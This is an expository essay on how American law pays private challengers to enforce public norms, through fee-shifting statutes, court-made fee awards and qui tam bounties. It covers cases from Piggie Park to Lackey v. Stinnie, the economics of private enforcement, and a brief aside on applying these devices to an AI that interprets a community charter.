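# Paying private challengers to enforce public norms: fee-shifting, qui tam rewards and AI interpreters

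## What a private attorney general is and how one is paid

A private attorney general is a private person who sues to enforce a public norm, not only to remedy a loss of their own. The name comes from the attorney general, the official who normally brings such cases for the government. The United States relies heavily on these suits. The people who bring them often gain little by winning, so American legislatures and courts have found several ways to pay for the suits.

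The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Newman v. Piggie Park Enterprises* (1968) were in that position. They brought a class action against the owners of five drive-in restaurants and a sandwich shop in South Carolina, who discriminated against Black customers at all six. They sued under Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars racial discrimination in restaurants, hotels and other places open to the public. Title II does not allow plaintiffs to recover damages, so they could win at most an injunction, a court order telling the owners to stop. That order would help every Black customer who might want to eat there about as much as it helped the plaintiffs, but without a special rule, the plaintiffs alone would have to pay the lawyers.

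*Rescuing the Private Attorney General* (Coffee, 1983) credits Judge Jerome Frank with coining the phrase. Frank used it in *Associated Industries of New York State, Inc. v. Ickes* (1943), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Federal officials had raised the minimum price of bituminous coal by 20 cents a ton in a market area that included New York State, and an association of New York firms, many of them large coal buyers, asked the court to review the orders. The statute provided for a Consumers' Counsel to represent coal buyers, but that official had not gone to court. The federal officials argued that because the statute provided for the Counsel, no consumer could ever bring such a challenge, however heavy the loss.

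Frank let the case proceed. He reasoned that since Congress could authorise the Attorney General to sue another official for exceeding his legal powers, it could give the same authority to private people, even those who sued only for the public's benefit. He called such people, "so to speak, private Attorney Generals". Frank was deciding who may sue, and people only later applied the phrase to the question of who pays.

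The term "private attorney general" is also used loosely. In 1983 Coffee called the concept "both a cliche and a crutch", which nearly everyone praised but few analysed. Some writers apply the term to the plaintiff and others to the plaintiff's lawyer, and the two can want different things from a case. Here it means the person who brings the suit. "Challenger" is broader and covers anyone who claims that somebody has broken a public norm, whatever scheme pays them.

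### Who pays the lawyers

In most American litigation each side pays its own lawyer, win or lose, under what is called the American rule. Under the English rule the loser also pays the winner's lawyer. Justice White set out the history of both rules in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alyeska Pipeline Service Co. v. Wilderness Society* (1975). English courts could award lawyers' fees to successful plaintiffs as early as 1278, and to successful defendants from 1607. In 1796 the U.S. Supreme Court struck out $1,600 in lawyers' fees that a lower court had counted as part of the damages, because the general practice of the country was against such awards. An 1853 statute limited the lawyers' fees a winner could recover from the loser to small scheduled sums.

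Neither rule gives a plaintiff a financial reason to sue if she can win an injunction but no money. Under the American rule, she pays her own lawyer whether she wins or loses. Under the English rule, she roughly breaks even if she wins and pays both sides' legal costs if she loses. She may still sue out of conviction or because a charity covers the cost.

Three devices change her position:

- **Statutory fee-shifting.** A statute makes the losing side pay the winner's lawyer. It is one-way when in practice only winning challengers benefit, and then a challenger who wins breaks even and one who loses owes only her own lawyer.
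- **Court-awarded fees for public benefit.** Judges order the same payment without a statute, because the suit served the public. Federal courts did this for a time and no longer may.
- **Qui tam.** A private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of what the defendant pays. This is the only one of the three that can leave the challenger better off than if the violation had never happened.

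### Fees by statute, and the doctrine that judges made

Title II contains a fee provision. It lets the court, in its discretion, award "a reasonable attorney's fee" to the prevailing party, meaning the side that has won enough to claim one. In *Piggie Park* the appeals court read this narrowly and told the trial judge to award fees only so far as the owners had raised defences in bad faith and for delay. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading with a short argument. Federal courts could already make a bad-faith litigant pay the other side's fees, so Congress would have had no need of a new provision just to punish bad faith. Its purpose must have been to encourage people to sue. If winners had to carry their own costs, few victims of discrimination could afford to ask for an injunction from which everyone would benefit. A plaintiff who obtains one should therefore ordinarily recover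 fees, unless special circumstances would make the award unjust. (The owners were poorly placed to plead special circumstances. One of their defences was that the Act contravened the will of God.)

The provision mentions only a "prevailing party", which could be either side. The Court added the presumption in favour of successful plaintiffs, which made the provision a means of enforcing the statute.

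O'Connor and Epstein (1985), in *Bridging the Gap Between Congress and the Supreme Court*, date the erosion of the American rule from this combination of the 1964 Act and the Court's expansive reading of it. The dating seems a little too neat, because Congress had been making exceptions for decades. Justice White's list of federal fee statutes in *Alyeska* runs to more than two dozen and includes the Securities Act of 1933 and the Communications Act of 1934. After 1964, though, fee awards became a mainstay of groups that sue in the public interest, which O'Connor and Epstein say came to depend on them for a substantial part of their operating budgets.

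The federal appeals court in Washington then applied the reasoning of *Piggie Park* to a case in which no statute provided for fees. In March 1970 the Wilderness Society and two other environmental groups sued to stop the Secretary of the Interior from issuing permits for the trans-Alaska oil pipeline. They won on a technical point, because a 1920 statute limited a pipeline's right-of-way across public land to the width of the pipe plus 25 feet on each side, and the pipeline company, Alyeska, had asked for much more. Congress promptly changed the statute and the project went ahead.

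The remaining question was who would pay for the 4,455 hours the groups' lawyers had worked. The appeals court held that the groups had acted as private attorneys general by vindicating "important statutory rights of all citizens". It also held that the cost of fighting well-financed opponents would deter others from doing the same. A statute appeared to forbid charging the federal government, and the court thought it would be wrong to charge the State of Alaska, so it ordered Alyeska to pay half the bill.

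The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to two. Its main objection was that judges had no principled way to decide which laws were important enough to justify a fee award. If a limit on the width of a right-of-way qualified, many other statutes would too. Judges would also have to decide whether winning defendants could collect, whether awards were compulsory, and whether any presumption favored or opposed an award. Congress had answered those questions differently in different statutes. For instance, it made fees mandatory for a winning antitrust plaintiff but allowed them in patent cases only when the case was exceptional. The majority also noted that the alleged lawbreaker was a federal official, yet the government was the one party the courts could not order to pay fees.

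This last point is the strongest against a court-made doctrine, at least where the norm binds the state. The first is weaker than it looks, since judges weigh public importance in other settings. It still has some force, because a challenger deciding whether to sue cannot count on payment if she cannot predict whether a judge will find her statute important enough.

*Alyeska* ended the power of federal judges to award fees under federal law simply because a suit had served the public, but it left some older exceptions standing. A litigant who recovers or preserves a fund for others can still take legal costs out of that fund, and a court can charge fees to a party who acts in bad faith or wilfully disobeys its orders. Federal courts hearing claims under state law generally follow that state's fee rules.

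Justice White asked how, under the rejected doctrine, a court could ever refuse fees to someone suing under section 1983, the statute that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. The next year, Congress passed the Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976, which allows courts to award a reasonable fee to the prevailing party in section 1983 cases and in suits under several other civil rights laws. Courts usually start by multiplying a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable hourly rate. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that citizens could not assert their rights unless they had a chance to recover the cost of doing so. Under federal law, a private attorney general can now recover fees on that ground if Congress has provided for them in the statute at issue.

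### Qui tam

While fee-shifting removes a cost, qui tam adds a bounty, which is a payment beyond the challenger's own costs and losses. Qui tam is also much older. Its name abbreviates a Latin phrase for someone who sues on the king's behalf as well as his own. Justice Scalia traced its history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). Around the end of the thirteenth century, people who had suffered a private wrong began to plead the Crown's interest alongside their own, because that got them into the respected royal courts. In the following century, Parliament passed statutes that let informers collect part of the penalty even if they had suffered no injury. One of these, from 1331, prohibited selling goods after a fair had closed.

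Informers abused these laws, especially obsolete ones that people had forgotten. Parliament responded in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries by penalising vexatious informers, restricting where they could sue, giving them less time to do so, and repealing many of the old acts. But informer suits survived in England until 1951, when the Common Informers Act abolished those that remained.

Informers sued government officials as well as private traders. Beck (2018), in *Qui Tam Litigation Against Government Officials*, shows that English and then American legislatures routinely used informers to police officials from the fourteenth century to the eighteenth. The first federal Congresses authorised such suits against revenue officers, census workers, treasury officials and postal employees, among others. Beck finds that legislatures had three purposes: to monitor government activity spread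 across distant places, to overcome officials' resistance to legislative commands, and to give the public confidence that officials were acting lawfully. An informer did not need to have been injured himself, because the law treated the offence as a wrong to everyone.

The main surviving American qui tam law is the False Claims Act. Congress passed it in 1863 against contractors who were defrauding the Union Army, according to *Qui Tam Can; Qui Tam Can't*, a law-journal analysis of the *Stevens* case. The early Act made defendants pay double damages and gave half of the recovery to the person who sued. In 1943, Frank cited it as his example of a law that creates private attorneys general. Congress severely cut back the Act that same year and revived it only in 1986.

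Under the modern False Claims Act, as the U.S. Supreme Court described it in 2000, a defendant who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The private plaintiff, called the relator, generally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. The defendant also owes the relator's legal fees. If a contractor overbilled the government by $1 million and the court awarded the full $3 million, a relator whose case the government took over would collect between $450,000 and $750,000, leaving penalties aside, whereas the *Piggie Park* plaintiffs won a complete victory and collected nothing for themselves.

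A share of the recovery can reward a challenger only when the lawsuit brings in money. If the remedy is an injunction, or a declaration that an official has misread the law, there is no sum to divide. A legislature that wants to offer a bounty in such cases must set an amount and find someone to pay it.

### Replacing the state or supplementing it

Farhang (2010) reports in *The Litigation State* that private parties brought 97 percent of the 1.65 million lawsuits enforcing federal laws "over the past decade", and the federal government brought 3 percent. He argues that Congress encouraged this pattern on purpose. When Congress is at odds with the president, it does not trust agencies under the president's influence to carry out its laws, so it writes statutes that attract private lawyers.

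The 97 percent figure covers all private suits under federal law, including many by people who mainly want compensation for themselves, so the share brought by private attorneys general in the sense used here must be smaller. The figure also weights all suits equally, although a single government case can address more misconduct than a hundred private ones.

The figure also covers both challengers who replace the state and those who supplement it. Under Title II as it stood in *Piggie Park*, the Attorney General could start a case only on a reasonable belief that there was a "pattern or practice" of discrimination. If one restaurant turned away one customer, nobody would sue unless that customer did, and her suit replaced the state's. But the Attorney General could also ask to join a private suit of general public importance, and the plaintiff then supplemented the government's effort. In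 the coal case, the buyers replaced an official whose job was to represent them but who stayed out of court. Under the False Claims Act, a relator can do either, depending on whether the government takes over the case.

This difference affects what the public gets for the reward. When a challenger supplements the state, the public gains only what the government would have missed or done worse alone. That may be a lot, if the challenger has inside knowledge of a hidden fraud, or almost nothing, if officials were about to file the same case. When a challenger replaces the state, the reward pays for the entire enforcement effort, but no public official has approved the case, and the defendant and the court bear the cost if it is a bad one.

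### Charters and their interpreters

The same devices might be useful against a new kind of official. Suppose that a community gives an AI system, the AI interpreter, authority to decide what its founding text, the charter, means and how it applies. A departure is any ruling that the charter, properly read, does not permit. One departure may harm each person very little, finding it may take long and skilled work, and those who run the interpreter may not want to publicize it. Legislatures have paid outsiders to sue in much the same conditions. The comparison is weakest on proof. Beck notes that the old informer statutes tended to set specific duties backed by financial penalties, but the meaning of a charter may itself be in dispute, and somebody has to settle it before anyone can earn a reward.

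## Deciding whether private challengers need to be paid

A challenger who cares only about money sues when pA > c, where p is her chance of winning, A is the amount she collects if she wins and c is the cost of the suit. She therefore needs a chance of winning above c/A. Some people will sue on worse terms out of conviction, but a legislature cannot count on one turning up for every breach.

In a hypothetical case, a breach costs 1,000 people $200 each. A suit costs $60,000 and has a 50 percent chance of success. A victim who sues alone would recover $100 on average, so nobody sues.

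Fee-shifting covers only part of a challenger's expected legal costs, because she recovers her fees only if she wins. If she has a 50 percent chance of winning and a $60,000 legal bill, her expected recovery is $30,000. To let her break even, the court would have to award twice her fees, or four times her fees if her chance of winning were 25 percent. The U.S. Supreme Court does not let judges raise fees for risk under the usual federal statutes. A lawyer who charges nothing unless the client wins takes on the same shortfall.

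A bounty can close the gap. If the defendant must pay $600,000, which is three times the total loss, and the challenger keeps 25 percent, the challenger receives $150,000.

| What the challenger collects if she wins | Amount | Chance of winning she needs | Average result at a 50 percent chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her own loss | $200 | No chance is high enough | −$59,900 |
| Her own loss and her legal fees | $60,200 | 99.7% | −$29,900 |
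| Her own loss and double her legal fees | $120,200 | 49.9% | +$100 |
| A 25 percent bounty | $150,000 | 40% | +$15,000 |
| A 25 percent bounty and her legal fees | $210,000 | 29% | +$45,000 |

The victims could also pool their claims in a class action. Together they have $200,000 at stake, and half of that exceeds $60,000. But a lawyer has to organise the case, and *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) points out that the court gives the lawyer only a fraction of the damages. If the fraction were a third, the lawyer would need a 90 percent chance of winning to break even. Pooling also doesn't help challengers who want an injunction and have no damages to pool.

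### How fee rules change filing, spending and settlement

*Indemnity of Legal Fees* (Katz, 1998) surveys the economic theory of fee rules, most of which compares the American rule with the English one. Suppose each side spends c on its lawyers and a winning plaintiff is awarded A. Under the American rule, the plaintiff expects to gain from suing if her chance of winning is above c/A. Under the English rule, she pays both sides' bills if she loses, so her chance must be above 2c/(A + 2c). Under one-way fee-shifting, she pays only her own bill if she loses, so her chance must be above c/(A + c).

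If each side spends $60,000 and the plaintiff has $50,000 at stake, she never sues under the American rule. She needs a 71 percent chance of winning to sue under the English rule and a 55 percent chance under one-way fee-shifting. With $200,000 at stake, she needs a 30 percent chance under the American rule, 37.5 percent under the English rule and 23 percent under one-way fee-shifting.

The English rule favours small claims that are likely to succeed, while the American rule favours large claims with worse odds. Katz notes that some long shots are worth bringing because they test or clarify the law, and challenges under a contested public norm will often do this. The English rule also makes losing more expensive, which deters people who dislike risk, however good their case. One-way fee-shifting avoids both problems but lets in more weak suits.

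Fee-shifting also tends to make each lawsuit more expensive. A plaintiff who is 90 percent sure of winning expects to bear only 10 cents of each extra dollar she spends on lawyers. She also has more reason to spend, because the case now decides who pays the legal fees. Katz reports that in the standard model the two sides together spend more under the English rule than under the American rule, although courts limit the effect by shifting only reasonable fees. The $60,000 in the example would probably grow if the legislature added a fee provision.

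The theory gives little support to practising lawyers, who tend to believe that making losers pay encourages settlement. Suppose the 1,000 victims pool their claims and think they have a 75 percent chance of winning $200,000, while the defendant puts their chance at 25 percent. Each side's legal bill for a trial would be $60,000. Under the American rule, the victims will accept anything above $90,000, which is the $150,000 they expect from a trial less their legal bill. The defendant will pay up to $110,000, so they can settle. Under the English rule, each side thinks the other will probably have to pay both legal bills. The victims now want at least $120,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $80,000, so they go to trial. One-way fee-shifting changes these figures to $135,000 and $125,000, so they still go to trial.

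This result depends on both sides being optimistic about their chances of winning. If they disagree only about how much the claim is worth, fee-shifting need not hinder settlement. The extra risk and expense of a trial also encourage settlement, and Katz concludes that which effect is larger cannot be determined from theory alone.

Theory gives a clearer answer when fee-shifting is compared with multiplied damages. Katz cites an argument by Louis Kaplow, a scholar of law and economics, that multiplying damages achieves the same deterrence more cheaply than shifting fees, because it attracts the plaintiffs who can sue at the lowest cost. A bounty based on the damages should work the same way. In the example, an employee who already has the documents might need to spend only $30,000 to sue. With a $150,000 bounty, she needs a 20 percent chance of winning to break even, while an outsider needs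 40 percent. Fee-shifting reimburses each of them for what she spends, so the employee's low costs give her almost no advantage.

### Why payment can produce too much enforcement or too little

A suit can be worth bringing for the challenger but not for society, or the reverse. Shavell (1982), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit in a Costly Legal System*, explained that plaintiffs' disregard for the defendant's legal costs tends to produce too many suits, while their disregard for how suits affect other people's behavior tends to produce too few. Shavell (1997) extended the argument to settlement and to spending on trials.

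In the example, the two sides together spend $120,000 on lawyers, while the bounty only moves money from one person to another. If nobody was likely to repeat the breach, society spends $120,000 without deterring anything, even though the challenger expects to gain $15,000. If the prospect of such a suit prevents one more breach of the same size, it saves other people $200,000, so the suit is worth having even if no challenger would find it profitable.

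Shavell assumes that plaintiffs respond to their own costs and gains, and he measures the public value of a suit mainly by the harm it deters. That measure fits less well when a suit is meant to establish what a norm means, because the answer also helps people who were never going to break it. Even where the measure fits, a legislature has to estimate both plaintiffs' incentives to sue and the harm their suits deter before it knows whether to subsidise suits or discourage them.

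In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, the economists Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed that whoever catches and convicts an offender should keep the entire fine, and should pay the defendant's legal costs if the case fails. One of their main concerns was bribery. A salaried official gains little from enforcing a $600,000 penalty, so the offender can bribe him with much less than that. An enforcer who would keep the whole $600,000 is much harder to bribe. Under their proposal, the challenger in the example would need only an 18 percent chance of winning.

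The proposal needs competing enforcers and a way to stop offenders from collecting their own fines. Landes and Posner pointed out that an offender who learns an enforcer is about to catch him could have a friend report him first, collect the fine and return the money.

Landes and Posner's main objection was that private enforcers would catch too many offenders. If officials caught every offender, the right fine would equal the harm, but it is cheaper to catch fewer people and fine them more. For a harm of $200,000, catching one offender in ten and fining him $2 million deters about as well as catching all ten and fining each $200,000. An agency on a fixed budget can keep catching only one in ten. If private enforcers keep the fines, though, the $2 million fine will attract more of them until their costs use up the fines. In Landes and Posner's model, a higher fine always raises the share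 of offenders whom private enforcers catch, while under the best public policy it typically lowers that share.

The model assumes that fines are the only penalty, that they cost nothing to collect, and that private and public enforcers have the same costs. Landes and Posner acknowledged comparing private enforcers with an ideal agency, and that a real one might do worse. They also found that over-enforcement disappears when identifying the offender takes almost no effort, as in most accident and contract cases, because extra spending cannot raise a chance of detection that is already close to 100 percent. The risk is therefore greatest for hidden violations, where a legislature also most needs outside help.

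A legislature can reduce the reward by letting the challenger keep only part of the fine, as the False Claims Act does, but this revives the risk of bribery. In the example, the defendant owes $600,000 and the challenger receives $150,000, so both would gain from a secret payment of any amount in between to drop the case. Landes and Posner thought the risk was smaller where anyone else could bring the same case, but an insider may be the only person with the evidence.

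In *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1979; final version 1980), Polinsky found that private enforcers would do too little about serious harms because they have to cover their costs out of fines. When a violation is harmful enough, the best policy deters nearly everyone, so enforcers must spend heavily to make detection likely but have few violators to fine. A public agency can do this at a loss, but private firms will not.

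Polinsky illustrated the point with a population in which everyone has the same wealth and nobody can pay a fine larger than that. If everyone has $100,000, that is also the maximum fine. A violation is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $100,000 to the person committing it, and a system able to catch every violator would cost $25,000 per member of the population. Competing private enforcers would then catch 75 percent of violators, because fines just cover costs at that rate. An ideal agency with the same costs would catch half that share if each violation did $62,500 of harm, and the same share if each did $100,000. If each did $125,000 or more, the agency would make detection certain and deter everyone, while private enforcers would still catch only 75 percent.

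Polinsky showed that paying competing enforcers more than the fine can correct the shortfall in enforcement, though it also gives them a reason to fabricate offences. The higher payment does not work when one enforcer has a monopoly, because that enforcer earns nothing once everyone obeys. In Polinsky's example, a monopolist would never catch more than half the violators, however large the bounty.

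Polinsky's result depends on costs that enforcers must pay even if nobody offends, such as the wages of police officers on street corners. A lawsuit costs nothing until there is a breach to sue over, and a believable threat to sue may prevent the breach. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to paying for routine monitoring with bounties than to paying for lawsuits with them.

### Choosing between public enforcement, fees and bounties

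A legislature should first check whether the victims already have enough at stake to sue. If each of the 1,000 people had lost $200,000, any of them would have had reason to sue without a reward. If the victims have too little at stake, the choice depends mainly on who holds the information, whether anyone can put a price on the harm, and whether the public enforcer is willing to act.

When someone has to audit or patrol to find violations, an agency usually has the advantage. Landes and Posner observe that two private enforcers auditing the same taxpayer's books would waste effort. If the harm is grave and the agency is willing to act, Polinsky's argument favours public enforcement even when it costs more than private enforcement. When victims know what happened and who did it, the main obstacle to suing is the legal bill, which fee-shifting addresses provided the award reflects the risk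 of losing.

When only insiders know about a violation, they usually need a bounty, because fee awards pay the lawyer but don't compensate an employee who loses her job. Suppose the challenger in the example expects to lose $100,000 in earnings whether or not she wins. Her costs rise to $160,000, so the $150,000 bounty would not cover them even if she were certain to win. If winning also entitled her to legal fees, she would need a 76 percent chance of winning to break even.

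When the harm has no price and the bounty has to be a fixed sum, the legislature would have to offer at least $120,000 to make it worthwhile to bring a suit that costs $60,000 and has an even chance of winning. It would have little way of knowing whether the suit was worth that much to the public. Fee awards avoid this guess because they are based on the work done. They are therefore the safer choice when the remedy is an injunction or a declaration and no insider has to take a large personal risk.

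Bounties suit clear and narrow rules better than broad ones. Landes and Posner argue that most rules, read literally, forbid some conduct that nobody meant to forbid. A sensible agency does not bring cases over that conduct, but a challenger who earns a bounty for each win has no reason to hold back. Making losing challengers pay the defendant's costs would not deter these cases, because the challengers would win them.

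An agency can also abuse its freedom not to bring cases. Landes and Posner noted evidence that American officials had sometimes enforced the tax laws more harshly against opponents of the party in power. Officials have even less reason to act when the violator is their own agency or the government they serve. Private challengers are most valuable in these cases, and a legislature may reasonably accept some over-enforcement to get them. A share of the recovery won't reward them if the government would only be paying itself, but the legislature can instead order the government to pay a winning challenger's fees, or set up a bounty fund that the violator does not control.

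## Writing a fee-shifting rule

A legislature writing a fee-shifting rule must decide who pays the winning challenger's legal fees, who counts as the winner, how much the winner collects, and whether the two sides can bargain the fee away. Congress left most of this open. Section 1988, the main fee provision for federal civil rights cases, lets courts award a "prevailing party" a "reasonable attorney's fee" and specifies little else. The U.S. Supreme Court has decided the rest case by case. California's rules differ on several points.

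Suppose a challenger sues a state official under section 1983. She asks a federal court to declare a state law unconstitutional and to forbid the official to enforce it. She does not seek damages. Her lawyer works 300 hours at a reasonable rate of $400 an hour, so the bill is $120,000.

### Who has to pay

*Piggie Park* established that winning civil rights plaintiffs should ordinarily collect fees. In *Christiansburg Garment Co. v. EEOC* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a winning defendant can collect them only if the suit was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation, though it need not prove bad faith. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the ban on job discrimination, had sued a clothing company over a worker's old complaint. The company won because the agency's new power to sue covered only complaints still pending, and this one was not.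 The Court refused the company's request for fees.

The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen plaintiffs to enforce an important policy, and that a losing defendant, unlike most losing plaintiffs, has broken federal law. It also warned judges not to conclude that a suit was unreasonable just because it failed. The Court later applied the same test to section 1983 suits. When only some of a plaintiff's claims are frivolous, *Fox v. Vice* (2011) lets the defendant recover only the costs those claims added.

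This test makes American civil rights fee-shifting one-way. The exception for frivolous suits deters hopeless cases but does little to deter merely weak ones.

Section 1988 covers suits against state and local officials. Challengers suing the federal government mostly rely on the Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980. In *Greenidge v. Collins* (2026), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many money claims against the government, describes the Act as a waiver of sovereign immunity. This means the government has consented to pay legal bills that courts could not otherwise order it to pay.

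The consent is limited. The government owes nothing if its position was "substantially justified", which the Supreme Court interprets as justified enough to satisfy a reasonable person. The Act also excludes wealthy individuals and large businesses, and it normally caps the hourly rate at $125 in 1996 dollars, or roughly $250 today. At that rate, 300 hours of work would bring in about $75,000, and the challenger or her lawyer would have to cover the other $45,000.

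The first limit applied to Robert Holman, a farmer who challenged a 2021 federal program that paid off the debts of "socially disadvantaged" farmers, a group the Department of Agriculture defined by race. He won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until trial, and Congress then repealed the program. In *Holman v. Vilsack* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit denied him fees because it found that the government's position during the litigation had been substantially justified.

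Southeastern Legal Foundation's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to hear Holman's case, argued that appeals courts disagree about how much weight to give an agency's conduct before the suit. The Act counts both that conduct and the government's arguments in court as part of the government's position, but doesn't specify how to weigh them. An agency that acts unreasonably and then hires good lawyers can therefore owe fees in some courts but not in others.

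The defence has a larger problem when the meaning of the norm is in dispute. It saves public money in close cases, but those are also the cases that clarify the law. A challenger who wins on an open question will often recover no fees, because the government's losing position was reasonable. Section 1988 has no such defence, and a legislature that wants challengers to test a disputed text should probably leave it out.

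A fee-shifting rule should also list the proceedings it covers. The Equal Access to Justice Act applies to "any civil action" other than tort cases, and the meaning of that phrase is still unsettled forty-six years after the Act passed. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide in *Montoya Palacios v. Liggins* (2026) whether it includes petitions for release from immigration detention.

### Who counts as the winner

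A challenger who obtains a final judgment has plainly won. The harder cases are those in which the government changes course first.

For years most federal appeals courts applied the catalyst theory, under which a challenger earns fees if her suit caused the defendant to change its conduct, even without a judgment. The Supreme Court rejected the theory five to four in *Buckhannon Board & Care Home v. West Virginia Department of Health and Human Resources* (2001). A company that ran assisted-living homes had failed a state inspection because some residents could not have left the building unaided in a fire, as state law required. It sued under federal disability and housing laws. The state legislature then abolished the requirement, which made the case moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. The Court denied the company fees because no court had ordered the change.

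The majority worried that the catalyst theory could reward a meritless suit that a defendant had ended for its own reasons, and that judges would have to investigate why officials had acted. It also thought officials might hesitate to change a policy if doing so exposed them to a fee award.

The last argument seems weak. Suppose the state in the example sees after 100 hours that it will probably lose. Under the catalyst theory it owes $40,000 if it gives way then and $120,000 if it waits until the end, so it has good reason to give way early. Under *Buckhannon* it owes nothing at either point, so its only reason to give way sooner is to save its own legal costs. Law360's *Is The 'Prevailing Party' Over For Civil Rights Attys?* describes a case in which officials waited until the eve of trial to give a prisoner the transfer he had sued for. His lawyer had to go to a federal appeals court to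 recover what she called a "very limited" fee.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) dealt with challengers who had already won some relief from a judge. Virginia automatically suspended the driving licence of anyone who failed to pay court fines or costs. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025), describes how Damian Stinnie, who needed a car to look for work, learned of his suspension only when the police stopped him. He then missed a court date because he was in hospital for cancer treatment, and the court added $117 to his debt.

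Stinnie and other drivers sued the state's Commissioner of Motor Vehicles. In December 2018, after an evidentiary hearing, a judge found that they would probably show that the law denied them due process, and ordered the Commissioner to stop enforcing it against them. The Commissioner did not appeal. About four months before trial, he asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because the legislature had suspended the practice and was likely to repeal the law. The judge paused the case, and the legislature repealed the law in April 2020. By then the injunction had protected the drivers for 16 months.

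Seven justices held that the drivers had not prevailed. Chief Justice Roberts started from a 1968 legal dictionary, which defined the prevailing party as the one who has successfully maintained a claim at the end of the suit. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction only predicts who will win, often on incomplete evidence. In *Sole v. Wyner* (2007), protesters won an injunction that let them form a nude peace sign on a Florida beach, then lost the case. The Court denied them fees because their victory had not lasted.

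*Sole* requires a lasting change in the legal relationship between the parties, and *Buckhannon* requires a court to have ordered the change. Roberts combined the two, and the Supreme Court added that a court order must also make the change last. The injunction had changed the drivers' position, but the legislature made that change permanent, so the drivers failed the test.

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, drew the opposite conclusion from the same dictionary definition. She argued that it requires success at the end of the suit, but not that the suit end with a judge's final ruling. When this suit ended, the drivers had their licences and an order that no court had reversed. She added that plaintiffs collect fees after a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce, even though nobody has decided who was right. Roberts replied that a consent decree conclusively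 resolves the claim, whereas a preliminary injunction does not.

All eleven federal appeals courts to consider the question had held that at least some preliminary injunctions could entitle plaintiffs to fees. The majority acknowledged that neither *Sole* nor *Buckhannon* settled the matter. Because the wording allows both readings, the practical arguments matter more than usual.

The majority argued, on practical grounds, that a clear rule avoids a second lawsuit about fees. States had made the same point in a brief published by the Utah Attorney General (2024), complaining that unpredictable tests imposed needless costs on them and their residents. Those costs are real, but a clear rule can also produce extra litigation, as Jackson noted, because a challenger who already has everything she needs from a preliminary injunction must now continue to judgment to recover her fees. Some challengers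 cannot continue, because an order letting someone march in a parade, for example, leaves her with no case once the parade is over.

The other dispute was about strategic mooting, in which, to avoid paying the challenger's legal fees, a government ends a case it expects to lose. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2024), a group that litigates against government agencies, argued in its brief that *Buckhannon* had encouraged this and that the Court should overrule it. The Supreme Court called the worry speculative. A claim for damages keeps a case from becoming moot whatever the defendant does, and a defendant who only stops the conduct must show it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not resume.

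The record in *Lackey* fits the worry rather well. The Commissioner had urged legislators to repeal the law, and Jackson's dissent quotes him telling them that repeal would end the case, "relieving the Department from continuing to incur costly legal fees". He may not have changed any votes, and he may have been thinking partly of the fees for the Department's own lawyers, but he saw repeal as a way to limit the cost of the suit.

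### How courts have applied *Lackey*

Lower courts have applied the rule beyond section 1988. After *Lackey*, the Supreme Court sent Holman's case back, and in *Robert Holman v. Thomas Vilsack* (2026) the Sixth Circuit denied his fees again in a three-page opinion, this time because he had never prevailed. The Northern District of California denied a much larger request in *Ramos v. Nielsen* (2025). Immigrants had challenged the government's decision to end temporary protection for people from several countries. They won a preliminary injunction in 2018, lost before three appeal judges in 2020, and then persuaded the full appeals court to rehear the case. One week before that hearing, the government restored the remaining protections. More than forty lawyers for the immigrants asked for about $3.7 million for some 7,900 hours of work. The trial judge waited for the *Lackey* decision and then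 denied the request.

A government can also undo a challenger's win on appeal by amending the law. Andrew Teter challenged Hawaii's ban on butterfly knives, lost in the trial court and won before an appeals panel. A larger group of judges then took up the case, but Hawaii amended the law before they decided it. In *Teter v. Lopez* (2025), the Ninth Circuit refused him fees. According to *Prevailing Party*, a post on the law blog California Attorney's Fees, one judge who agreed with the result was concerned that Hawaii had "gamed" the case.

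A government that waits too long does have to pay. The Department of Veterans Affairs dismissed an employee, Jennifer Neal, and an administrative judge set the dismissal aside and ordered back pay. The department appealed to a review board, but while the appeal was pending it reinstated her anyway, and the board then denied her fees because the case was moot. The Federal Circuit's *Neal v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2026) reversed. The judge had decided her claim rather than predicted the outcome, and the court observed that every appeals court to consider the point had let winners keep their fees when a case became moot on appeal. (It left open what would happen if an unrelated event had ended the case.)

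A plaintiff can earn fees even if the defendant never appears. California Attorney's Fees describes a July 2026 case in which a disabled shopper won an injunction against a store by default. The Ninth Circuit held that she had prevailed, even though the order only required the store to follow existing law. The drivers in *Lackey* earned no fees, despite a contested hearing with witnesses. Whether a plaintiff earns fees therefore depends on the form of the order, which is a poor guide to how well anyone has tested the claim.

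Challengers can partly adapt by asking the judge to merge the preliminary hearing with the trial, seeking an early final ruling on a purely legal question, or insisting on a consent decree instead of a private settlement. All of these depend on the judge's timetable or the defendant's cooperation. Challengers also risk being denied fees when a suit only sends a decision back to an agency. A soldier named Savelkoul obtained his Purple Heart after such a suit, but the Tenth Circuit denied him fees, partly because an error by the Army was not the trial court's reason for sending the case back.

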